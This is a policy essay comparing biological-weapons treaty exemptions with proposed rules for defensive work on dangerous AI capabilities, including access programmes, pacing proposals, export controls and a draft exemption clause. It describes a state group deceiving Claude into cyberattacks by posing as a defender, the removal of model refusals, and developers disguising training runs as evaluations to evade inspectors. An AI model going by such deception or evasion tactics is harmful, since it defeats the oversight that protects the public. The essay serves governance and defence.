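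Progress was faster in 2026. By the end of the February session, delegates had provisionally agreed about three-quarters of the text. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) puts the August figure at 93.5 per cent, including the whole section on annual reports and almost all of the passage on what future verification talks should cover. These percentages somewhat overstate the progress, because no paragraph binds any government until all governments accept the whole report.

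On verification, the draft would have the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027, set up another working group, so even complete success would not produce inspections. Delegates mostly disagree about what that group may discuss. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the United States proposed in February to limit verification to Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy stocks. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some would include the promise of peaceful cooperation in Article X. Delegates also disagreed over whether every verification measure must be legally binding.

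CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) notes that Russia has meanwhile pressed for its earlier proposal to add military laboratories abroad to the annual reports. The proposal plainly continues the argument over Ukraine, but it is reasonable to ask any state about such laboratories, because a government may do defence work outside its territory.

The working group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that artificial intelligence and biotechnology were making biological weapons more accessible (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The parties' annual meeting, scheduled for 14 to 16 December, was to set the dates of the review conference. Ambassador Leonardo Bencini had warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process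 risks imploding". Some delegates were already wondering privately whether another forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, personally suggested the Geneva Protocol. The Protocol bans use, so it could support investigations of alleged attacks, but it would not help check defence laboratories in peacetime.

### Verification by AI

President Trump surprised many diplomats in September 2025 by telling the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He gave no details. In December Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, suggested to delegates in Geneva that AI could help states fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He spoke of verification only as a possible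 later step.

The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) criticizes the United States for submitting no working paper and its officials for avoiding questions about how an AI verification system would work or earn trust. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* is more optimistic. It acknowledges that AI cannot create a verification regime that governments have not agreed to, but predicts that AI will improve how they collect, compare and interpret information.

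Software could start with the support unit's more than 2,300 annual reports, which are in six languages and hardly ever read. It could compare a country's report with its earlier ones, its scientific papers and its purchases, and flag a laboratory that is listed one year and missing the next. However, a false report would pass if it were consistent, and the forms do not include the quantities needed to calculate a material balance. As with any test for something rare, most flags would point to honest laboratories. Checking them would still require visits, which the parties have not agreed to allow.

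### What openness costs

Defence ministries fear that reports and visits will show an enemy which agents their vaccines and detectors cannot handle. This is a good reason to keep test results secret but a poor one to restrict annual reports, as nearly two-thirds of reporting states do. Every BWC party can read a restricted report, including Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. The restriction mainly keeps the reports from scientists, journalists and the country's own citizens, who are most likely to notice that a laboratory has been left out.

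Companies have more to lose from visits than from reports, since an inspector might see a production process or take away a valuable strain. Managed access reduces this risk without removing it. Inspections could begin with government defence laboratories, which have few commercial secrets and are the main users of the protective exemption. But a system confined to declared defence sites would miss supposedly civilian enterprises like Biopreparat and Al Hakam, which the two largest known violators used as cover.

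Of the drawbacks of declarations and inspections, the spread of dangerous knowledge is the hardest to limit. A published report can name a project's purpose and organism without explaining how to repeat the work, and the BWC's forms cover little more than that. Visits carry more risk, because inspectors must understand weapons work to recognise it, and they learn more at each site. An inspectorate would need to be small and carefully vetted, with strict rules on what its members may record.

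Trust can also come from sources besides openness, as other governments' confidence in South Africa after apartheid showed. In dozens of interviews there, Rappert and colleagues repeatedly heard people defend limits on transparency about Project Coast. A country that has not had a change of government cannot count on such goodwill. If it opens its laboratories only after an accusation, critics can say it has had time to clean them, as Iraq cleaned its own before the first biological inspectors arrived in 1991.

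## How AI rules and access programmes treat defensive work today

Anyone who restricts dangerous AI capabilities faces much the same problem as the BWC's drafters, because defenders need some of what the restrictions withhold. AI companies grant most of the existing exemptions and decide for themselves which customers count as defenders. A few exemptions are in law, and others appear in proposals to slow AI development.

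### Why defenders want dangerous capabilities

The main concerns are that AI models could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up the development of AI itself.

In cybersecurity, a model that finds a flaw in a bank's software is useful to both the bank and a thief. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, a system known for its security. OpenBSD's developers fixed the flaw after Anthropic reported it, but an attacker with the same model could have found it first.

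Biological capabilities are harder to judge. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, points out that a biological attack also requires materials, equipment and laboratory work, so there is unlikely to be a clear point at which a model becomes dangerous. Scores on SecureBio's index, which combines several tests of biological skill, have clearly risen with successive generations of models, but the tests don't directly measure how much a model would help an untrained person in a real laboratory. Vaccine developers want models with some of the same skills, such as troubleshooting failed experiments and designing proteins, and biosecurity specialists need to study what the models could do for an attacker.

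Safety researchers need the newest models because they have to test them for dangerous behaviour and increasingly use AI to do their own research. But a model that speeds up safety research can probably also speed up the development of its successor. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement.

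### Exemptions by purpose in law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion is much broader than a protective exemption because it covers attack as well as defence. It applies to an army's tools for breaking into enemy networks as well as those for guarding its own. The drafters had little choice, since the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

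The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so the Act applies if a company sells the same system to an army and to civilian customers. Britain's proposed word "independent" would have had a similar effect in the BWC.

The EU AI Act has two exclusions for research. One covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Neither requires the research to concern safety, so a company trying to make a model better at hacking benefits as much as one trying to measure the danger. The Act also makes some defensive study mandatory, because providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the market must evaluate them, including by simulating attacks.

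California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. These include the risk that a model gives expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons, or carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The definition excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, which again protects offensive as well as defensive work. Under the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025, a university did not count as a large developer when it was doing academic research.

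Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. The July 2026 policy on high-risk biology largely leaves out purely computational work, so it places few limits on tests of AI models. Export controls affect those tests more directly.

The European and American laws need fewer exemptions than the BWC does because they mostly require companies to assess and report risks. A law that banned a capability outright would have to specify whether a company could create it for a test.

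### Trusted access for cyber defenders

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. It gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million worth of free use. The partners could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software.

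Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 organisations. The count of flaws is good evidence that the defenders used the model for its intended purpose, but it does not show how many of the flaws attackers would have found or how many the owners have fixed.

In October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels of access for what the company calls qualifying security professionals. Members can use Anthropic's most capable models with fewer automatic blocks on cyber work.

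OpenAI began a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, it started with automated identity checks and later added higher levels for people who provide further proof that they are defenders. SecurityBrief US reported that the expansion was meant to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

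OpenAI's terms for business customers require applicants to show government identification, give details of their company and explain how they plan to use the models. Customers may use the models only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes". They may not share access with outsiders and must tell OpenAI if their circumstances change. If a customer breaks the terms and a third party suffers losses, the customer must cover OpenAI's liability without the usual cap. OpenAI can suspend anyone at its sole discretion.

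OpenAI's tier for governments is stricter than the law in one respect, because it prohibits offensive operations. A European army could build its own hacking tool without being subject to the AI Act, but its contract with OpenAI would prohibit it from using this tier to attack an enemy. The tier is also closed to general corporate security work, so a defence contractor may use it to protect an approved government system but not its own office network.

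An identity check establishes who the customer is, but the company still has to judge what the customer is doing. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, after falsely telling the model that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests. Anthropic's verification programme had not yet started, and a check on the supposed firm would have made the deception harder. But a government can set up a real company with real employees, as South Africa did for Project Coast. OpenAI acknowledges that its measures will not prevent all misuse.

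The opposite error is to block an honest defender. Anthropic expected this when it planned new safeguards in April, and said that security professionals whose legitimate work suffered would be able to apply for verification. Verification helps an established firm more than a hobbyist who finds flaws in open-source software and has no employer to vouch for them. OpenAI's terms let it ask for more documents before restoring a suspended customer's access, but give a wrongly rejected defender no independent appeal.

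### Biologists and the Fable restriction

Access for biologists has developed similarly. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a programme to give vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences a less restricted version. SecureBio complains that companies still make these decisions largely on their own, which has produced an uneven mix of company discretion, broad restrictions on some groups and open releases. It wants a national standard that would keep advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default.

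SecureBio also calls the early access to Mythos an "ad hoc success", because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. The release of another Anthropic model, Fable, two months later went much worse. Officials feared that users could get round its safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and the company withdrew the model worldwide. The department has since lifted the restriction but kept the right to reimpose it.

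Nationality is a poor test of who is a defender. Barring foreigners would have shut out a British hospital's security team while still letting in an American criminal. The order also gave Anthropic no time to set up exceptions, so honest users everywhere lost access to the model.

A national standard would at least let defenders know the rules in advance, and a biologist would not have to satisfy each company separately. But a bad decision in the standard could affect the whole industry. If it excluded small laboratories, for example, they could no longer turn to a more permissive company. BioTIER, one of SecureBio's tests, could help with part of this problem because it checks that a model allows harmless biology as well as refusing dangerous requests.

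### Exemptions from a slowdown

Proposals to slow AI development need exemptions too, because few people want to slow safety research as much. Amodei proposes a law requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Safety and security work can continue, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, and staff can still use older models for capabilities research.

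*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a more restrictive approach. A developer would register each version of a new model with an auditor and could use it only for safety testing until a set waiting period ended. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, such as damage that another model was already causing. A public body would later confirm or cancel that decision.

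| | Anthropic's experiment | Amodei's proposed law | annawang's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of wait | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 |
| What the company may not do | Use the new model for capabilities research | Use the new model to improve future frontier models | Use the new model internally at all, with two exceptions |
| Exceptions | None needed for safety work | None needed for work that does not improve future models | Safety testing and approved emergencies |
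| Outside control | None over the 14-day wait | An agency could lengthen the wait | An auditor registers versions and approves emergency use |

Anthropic bans one purpose, so a project that is hard to classify can go ahead unless someone decides that it is capabilities research. Under annawang's rule, the same project has to wait because only work that is clearly safety testing can proceed. The stricter rule makes cheating harder, but it also delays useful safety work, such as using the new model to write monitoring software.

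How much this matters depends partly on how much time a wait gains. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept the rule throughout. Both estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, and the first assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement. Lifland welcomes the idea but wants a longer wait and an international agreement.

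Häggström thinks the 14-day commitment is hopelessly inadequate. Even if AI had to pass through six more generations before humans lost control, and no work done during the waits helped the next generation, the company would gain only 84 days. The complaint about length is fair, but a short trial can still show whether staff can separate safety work from capabilities work. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

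The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent the creation of superintelligent AI until it can be made safe, proposed a stricter system in November 2025. Its draft treaty would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Calling a project safety research would not by itself make it lawful, because the ban depends partly on what the research leads to. The ban would be hard to apply because much AI research is dual-use, like the biology that the BWC's drafters declined to ban.

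### Who decides what counts as safety research

Training models on people's ratings of their answers illustrates that difficulty. Researchers developed the technique partly to make AI systems follow human wishes, and it also helped turn language models into popular commercial products. A reviewer who asked only about the researchers' purpose would have approved the work as safety research, while one who asked about its likely effects might have called it capabilities research, and both descriptions would have been accurate.

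Other projects are easier to classify. Testing whether a finished model can help with a weapon does little to improve the next model, unless the company trains on the results. Getting more capability out of the same computing power is plainly capabilities work, even if a safety team does it.

Anthropic decides what counts as capabilities research for its own 14-day wait, although it has a commercial interest in that research. The same problem arose when the CIA's lawyers approved the agency's own bomblet. Amodei's proposed law would place outside evaluators inside AI companies with roughly the access of employees, so they could presumably see how staff were using a new model. The law would also let an agency lengthen a wait, but that is different from the power to decide whether a particular project breaks it.

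An outside auditor, as annawang proposes, would be more independent but would have to judge unfamiliar research quickly. The Institute's treaty would give an international body a role in deciding which research to restrict. That would stop companies from choosing the most convenient government, but rival states would have to agree on how to classify work that each might want to keep secret.

### Export controls on safety tests

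American export law gives supporters of wider exemptions a strong example. To test whether a model could help with a biological weapon, evaluators have to ask it for dangerous information and record its answers. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that sharing the questions or results with a foreign colleague may require a government licence, even if both work in the same American office. The law treats such sharing as an export to the colleague's country.

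The Commerce Department controls dual-use information, such as proprietary details of how to produce certain pathogens and toxins. It requires no licence to share much of this information with citizens of countries in the Australia Group, which includes most of America's allies. The State Department controls information about agents designed or modified for military use. Its exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia do not cover biological agents, so a British specialist at an American company may need approval to discuss a test involving weaponised anthrax.

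An initial licence can take a month or more, while companies often want to finish their tests within weeks. They can delay the product, use only American testers or risk breaking the law. Using only Americans would exclude some of the best specialists in a small field. Another rule bars Americans anywhere in the world from providing a service that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think honest safety tests fall outside this rule, but they wanted the Commerce Department to say so.

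The controls can also penalise companies for responsibly keeping dangerous results secret. Both sets of rules exclude certain publicly available information, but a company's confidential test results generally do not qualify. The company may therefore need a licence to show a dangerous result to a foreign colleague who could help fix the problem.

It is harder to say how much testing the controls have prevented. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the controls were among the obstacles to safety testing, and asked for general permission to run tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without individual licences. Bloomfield and colleagues treat this as evidence of a real problem, but they describe no prosecution or cancelled test. OpenAI also had an interest in lighter regulation. Still, a company's lawyers might narrow a test without anyone outside the company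 hearing of it.

Export controls also give companies a reason to test their models, because a developer may be responsible for the export if its public model gives controlled information to a foreign user. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose a narrow exemption that would leave this responsibility in place. Approved organisations could share test information with screened specialists from low-risk countries if they kept records and accepted audits. This is easier to defend than a general permission because officials could later check whether the tests were genuine.

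### Tests that create what they measure

Some tests require a more dangerous model than the one a company plans to release. A model that refuses dangerous requests may still contain the knowledge needed to answer them, and someone who removes the refusals could extract that knowledge. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI made altered versions that were as capable as possible in biology and cyberattack, to estimate the worst that someone might do with the models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that these versions performed worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both areas. They might have given slightly more help with biology than other open models. These findings contributed to OpenAI's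 decision to release the models.

The study resembles threat characterisation in biology, but it had a better justification than most disputed biological projects. Anyone could have tried the same thing after the model's release, so OpenAI was not studying a speculative threat. The result also informed a decision that the company could still change. The study's main weakness is that attackers may later find better methods than the researchers used, so a reassuring result does not establish what the released model can do.

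The case for making an altered test version is weaker when the model is closed. Outsiders cannot alter a closed model directly unless they steal it, so the company's test version may be more dangerous than anything an attacker could obtain. Testers still have a reason to make one, since someone might steal the model or find a way round its refusals. But the company then has to guard the altered version, which a thief could copy without the company noticing anything missing.

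Companies also make less restricted models for customers. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4-Cyber to refuse fewer cybersecurity tasks and offered it to the highest tiers of its access programme. It also gave the model to government testers in the United States and Britain, according to SecurityBrief UK. A product like this has to remain available to many outside users for as long as defenders rely on it, whereas a test version can stay with a few researchers and be deleted when they finish.

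## Writing a defensive-research exemption for dangerous AI capabilities

A law that banned a dangerous AI capability outright would need an exemption for people who test safeguards against it. Its drafters could borrow six tools from the weapons treaties and national defence programmes: a purpose test, a quantity limit, a designated site, outside review, declarations and inspections. Each tool has to apply to something an official can identify. In AI that could be computing power, the staff on a project, the people with access to a model, or the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it can do.

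### What each tool would regulate

| Treaty tool | What it would regulate in AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose test | What staff may do with a model | One model serves almost every purpose |
| Quantity limit | Computing power used in training | Training becomes more efficient, so a fixed limit loosens |
| Designated site | Data centres and stored weights | A thief can copy weights without removing anything |
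| Outside review | Projects and the staff who run them | Few people are both expert and independent |
| Declaration | Chips, training runs and people with access | The company writes its own records |
| Inspection | Chips, records and the models themselves | Inspectors may learn unrelated secrets |

Drafters would first have to define the restricted capability. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, argue from the history of biosecurity rules that tests of AI models should look for dangerous abilities, such as helping to create a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. They advise against basing the tests on a list of organisms, because a list would miss new threats, as the CWC's schedules once missed Novichok agents. Their argument is about tests, but the same reasoning applies to a ban.

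A quantity limit makes little sense for model weights, because a single copy can be duplicated for any number of users. It works better for computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

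The draft treaty also avoids most arguments about purpose by assuming that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, an accuser under the BWC instead has to show that a stock has no peaceful justification.

Scher and colleagues propose moving every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, into a declared facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect companies and universities but very few individuals.

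### Scholars who accept or reject the comparison

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares AI chips to nuclear material because both are dual-use, expensive, countable and made by a concentrated industry. It also takes lessons from the CWC, but warns that each of these analogies has significant limits.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adapts most of the OPCW's methods. It proposes usage reports from chips, secure receipts for computing power, cloud companies' records linked to verified customers, audits of large data centres and inspections at a government's request. The proposal relies on a rather generous view of the CWC, which it credits with making covert programmes hard to maintain. But Syria kept part of its arsenal undeclared, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that nobody has ever carried out a CWC challenge inspection.

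The main sceptics are Vaynman and Volpe, whose *Dual Use Deception* compares 24 military technologies on two features. The first is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, because inspectors need to see more when the two look alike. The second is how widely armies and industries use the technology, because wider use means each inspection exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty. Technologies with both problems fall into what they call a "dead zone" for arms control.

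Vaynman and Volpe place biotechnology since 1953 in the dead zone, along with drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles and outer-space technology. Agreements in this zone have failed except for the BWC, which they consider flawed because of its verification problems. Chemical weapons fall outside the zone because armies used them for a narrow range of tasks, even though industry uses chemicals widely. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be widely used and its military uses to be hard to distinguish from civilian ones, so they expect efforts to control it to fail.

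Vaynman and Volpe's history of space weapons suggests that the timing of an agreement matters. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon fairly well, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 did without inspections. Satellites then gained many more military and civilian uses, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. One could reasonably infer that governments should agree on AI rules while large training runs are still easy to detect, although Vaynman and Volpe do not draw that conclusion.

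Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is less pessimistic about computing power. A large cluster needs chips, electricity and cooling, so outsiders can find it. But one cluster may run commercial products, permitted research and military work, and a foreign inspector who checked a single training run could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its chips. Better software for analysing the records would extract more secrets from the same data. Daley wants monitoring systems that reveal only the fact an inspector needs, but acknowledges that nobody knows whether they would work against a hostile state.

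These arguments are weaker for an exemption in national law. Vaynman and Volpe write about rival states that fear each other's inspectors. A government that inspects a company on its own territory does not expose the country's secrets to an enemy, though the company may still worry about its trade secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of possession. Under such a rule, governments could respond only after some harm is done. That may be acceptable when customers misuse a model already on sale, but it is a poor rule for a model that someone has deliberately made more dangerous, because nobody can recall the weights once they are stolen.

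### Where the comparison fails

An inspector can watch chemists destroy a kilogram of sarin and know that it is gone, but watching an engineer delete a set of model weights does not rule out other copies. Daley writes that a monitoring system that detects a forbidden model only after someone has trained and copied it "provides information, not a warning". An AI exemption therefore depends more than the chemical one on approval before the work and supervision during it.

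The BWC's test of an agent's "type" also has no good equivalent for AI, because almost any general-purpose model has a peaceful use, while few peaceful projects need a weapons strain of anthrax. A purpose test has to apply to each project, since a test applied to the model would permit nearly everything.

The treaties bind states, which then pass laws that bind their companies. In AI, private companies hold the most capable models and employ many of the people who understand them, so a regulator may have to recruit reviewers from the industry it regulates. The companies also compete, so if one stretches an exemption to improve its products, the others will come under pressure to do the same.

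Many defenders against cyberattack also need access to dangerous AI capabilities. One defence laboratory can test masks for a whole army, but thousands of organisations have to find the flaws in their own software. The CWC's limit of a single small-scale facility is therefore a reasonable model for creating a dangerous capability, but not for using one in defence.

Treaty procedures are also slow. The CWC's new rules on Novichok agents took effect 27 months after the Salisbury attack. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall to about a twelfth in 27 months, so a limit that was safe at the start might be far too loose by the end. The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would let the head of its technical body tighten a limit at once, with member governments deciding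 within 30 days whether to keep the change.

### Where AI is easier to check

A company can count its chips, and the chips can record the jobs they run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company log every job's computing time, model, data and user, then publish the share of its computing power that went to improving capabilities. In the paper's example, that share is 66 per cent without a slowdown and 20 per cent with one.

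Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. The BWC's annual reports include no comparable figures on stocks.

AI tests are also easier to repeat than biological experiments. A second evaluator using the same weights, questions and settings should get nearly the same result, whereas repeating a vaccine trial requires new animals and a new culture. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors rerun declared jobs to check that they match the developer's description. Inspectors can detect a false description this way, but not a job that the developer never declared.

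### A draft clause and an honest project

Suppose a company uses a program that reads its model's answers and blocks any that would help with cyberattacks. An evaluator wants to know whether this safeguard would still work on a more capable model. The evaluator plans to train a copy of the current model to find software flaws more reliably, run it against the safeguard on a sealed network, and count the dangerous answers that get through. The result would help the company decide whether to strengthen the safeguard before its next release, but the project would also create a model that is better at hacking than the one the company sells.

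The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues includes an exemption that might cover this. Its technical body could authorise "safety evaluations", including some training runs large enough to fall under the general ban, if the body's head considered them safe and neither the United States nor China objected. The exemption is surprisingly loose for such a strict treaty. It does not define a safety evaluation or require anyone to delete the resulting model.

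A tighter clause, drawing on the experience of the weapons treaties, might read as follows. It is a sketch, not an existing proposal.

1. A developer or evaluator may create or strengthen a restricted capability only to answer a written question about a safeguard, and only if no less dangerous test can answer it.
2. The permission ends if the computing power, the number of copies or the number of people with access exceeds what the approved plan needs. No project may exceed a ceiling that the regulator reviews every three months.
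3. The work and the weights must stay at a site registered with the regulator.
4. A reviewer whom the developer neither employs nor chooses must approve the plan before work starts, and may stop it at any time. The reviewer must decide within ten working days. A refusal binds every other developer that proposes the same work.
5. The developer must log every run, including failures, and report to the regulator within 30 days of finishing.
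6. The developer must delete the strengthened weights by a date in the plan, with the reviewer present. Nobody may use the weights, their outputs or the project's training data to improve another model.

The evaluator's project meets the purpose requirement because it tests whether one safeguard would fail against a particular level of skill. A stated purpose of "studying future cyber risks" would not be specific enough. The reviewer should also ask whether the evaluator could borrow an existing stronger model instead of making a new one.

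For **scale**, suppose the plan needs 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, one copy of the model and five staff. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips would take 7.3 days, or about 2,800 chip-hours, to perform 10²² operations, so the project would use about 7 × 10²². Under their treaty it would need approval, but it would stay below the separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model. As in the CWC, the project would lose its permission if it broke any one condition.

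The site would be a sealed part of a registered data centre with no remote access. Outside evaluators would have to travel there, which would exclude some good researchers. That drawback seems acceptable for a few dangerous projects a year, but not for ordinary testing.

The rule on the **reviewer** is meant to prevent two failures that occurred in the American biological programme. The CIA's lawyers approved its own bomblet, and the plan to remake a Russian anthrax strain moved from one agency to another until one accepted it. The deadline is ten days, rather than the 90 that the American policy of July 2026 normally allows for biological projects, because a new model could make the result useless within months.

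The evaluator would give the regulator the full results, including failed runs, because a developer could otherwise claim afterwards that unexplained computing was used for runs that failed. The public would learn the project's subject, size and reviewer, but not the training method.

The disposal requirement is the weakest part of the exemption. The CIA officer who kept shellfish toxin kept it because it had been hard to make, and an engineer may be reluctant to delete an unusually capable model for the same reason. The reviewer could hold part of the key to the encrypted weights from the first day, so that a stolen file would be useless. But someone might still copy the decrypted weights while the model was running, and the staff would remember how they had trained it.

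### When a developer calls training a test

Suppose a developer has a cluster of 1,000 H100 chips and says it used the cluster for safety tests throughout a 30-day month. The cluster could supply 1,000 × 30 × 24 = 720,000 chip-hours. The declared tests needed 60,000, about 8 per cent of that, so they don't account for the other 660,000.

The declared tests do not account for the cluster's full capacity, but this gap does not prove that anyone trained a model. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, 660,000 chip-hours could supply about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice their general limit, so the developer had the means to commit a serious violation. An inspector must then rule out the innocent uses. The amounts below are invented to show the method.

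| Use | Chip-hours | Evidence an inspector could request |
|---|---|---|
| Declared tests | 60,000 | Reruns of a sample |
| Idle time and repairs | 150,000 | Electricity and temperature records |
| Answering customers' requests | 350,000 | Billing and network records |
| Failed and repeated runs | 40,000 | Error logs and partial results |
| Unexplained | 120,000 | None yet |
| Total | 720,000 | |

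If the records could be wrong by 6 per cent of the total, error might explain 43,200 of the 120,000 missing chip-hours. The other 76,800 would be enough for about 2.7 × 10²³ operations, well above the limit for further training of an existing model. The inspector therefore has good reason to question staff and examine saved weights. An accusation would be premature, because a researcher might have run a permitted project without logging it, or an intruder might have used the chips.

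As with Iraq's missing growth medium, the comparison can discredit a declared use without showing the real one. Weapons inspectors can count unused growth medium in a warehouse, but AI inspectors could not establish later whether chips had been idle unless someone had recorded the chips' electricity use and activity at the time.

In a large company, a small percentage error can also hide a large amount of computing. For a fleet of 100,000 such chips, 6 per cent of a month's capacity is 4.3 million chip-hours, enough for about 15 times the treaty's general limit. Accounting for the whole fleet could show that a company had broadly shifted its effort away from capabilities, but would not rule out one forbidden model. Inspectors would need to follow individual jobs to do that.

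A more careful developer would leave no gap by logging the training run itself as an evaluation. Inspectors could often detect this, because training changes a model's weights, while an ordinary evaluation puts questions to a finished model. According to Scher and colleagues, training with 2025 methods also needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does.

But the honest project above also involves training, so the inspector must find out what happened to the result. The developer should be able to show a question approved in advance, a report on the safeguard and a record of deletion. If the company's next product has the same new skill and nobody wrote the report, the evaluation label is probably false. The company might also have trained on the test's problems. In the sample log that Dean and Larsen publish, one research entry lists an evaluation script beside what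 appear to be environments for reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, so a reader could not classify that job from its file names.

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) argues for a definition that still works when companies rename or adjust their activities. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but they would exempt some safety work so that companies can spend their remaining computing power on it.

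They also treat jobs that need little computing power as negligible. That is sensible when the aim is to slow overall progress, but would be a mistake in an exemption for dangerous capabilities. Removing a model's refusals can take very little computing power, much as the apartheid-era poisonings took very little poison. The draft clause therefore sets a ceiling on each project but no minimum size below which the rules stop applying.

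### The case against a narrow exemption

Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. He opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A narrow exemption could have a similar effect on a smaller scale, because people who obey it would have to wait ten days for a reviewer while attackers went ahead.

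The slow development of vaccines gives this objection some support. But 52 states reported protective programmes or measures against chemical weapons in 2025, despite the CWC's strict rules for defence laboratories. Strict rules on making the dangerous material evidently do not end defensive work, though masks become obsolete more slowly than software defences.

Scher and colleagues doubt that defenders could keep up even with more freedom. They expect AI to be able to attack important computer systems before anyone has used it to secure them all, and they think some threats, possibly including biological weapons, may be too hard to defend against. This supports both limiting new capabilities and giving defenders early access to existing ones, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The draft clause leaves such access to other rules and restricts only the creation of something more dangerous,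 which few defenders need to do.

Lawmakers could also help safety researchers by guaranteeing them computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its chips between capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, taking the extra computing power for safety research from customers' share does not change when new capabilities arrive. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, the best-timed version of this policy lowers it to 51 per cent in the main scenario, and if the chance is 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent.

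The starting risks are assumed, so these results are a reason to consider the policy, not a forecast. Gan also finds that committing to a fixed share for safety before knowing how well the research will work has little downside, unless safety work also advances capabilities. A guaranteed share would therefore need a definition of safety research that companies could not easily stretch.

### The case against a broad exemption

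A broad exemption could permit the race the ban was meant to stop, because almost any dangerous capability might be useful in a test. A company could train a better hacking model, call it a tool for testing safeguards, and use what it learned in its next product. Its competitors could then say they needed equally strong models to test their own safeguards.

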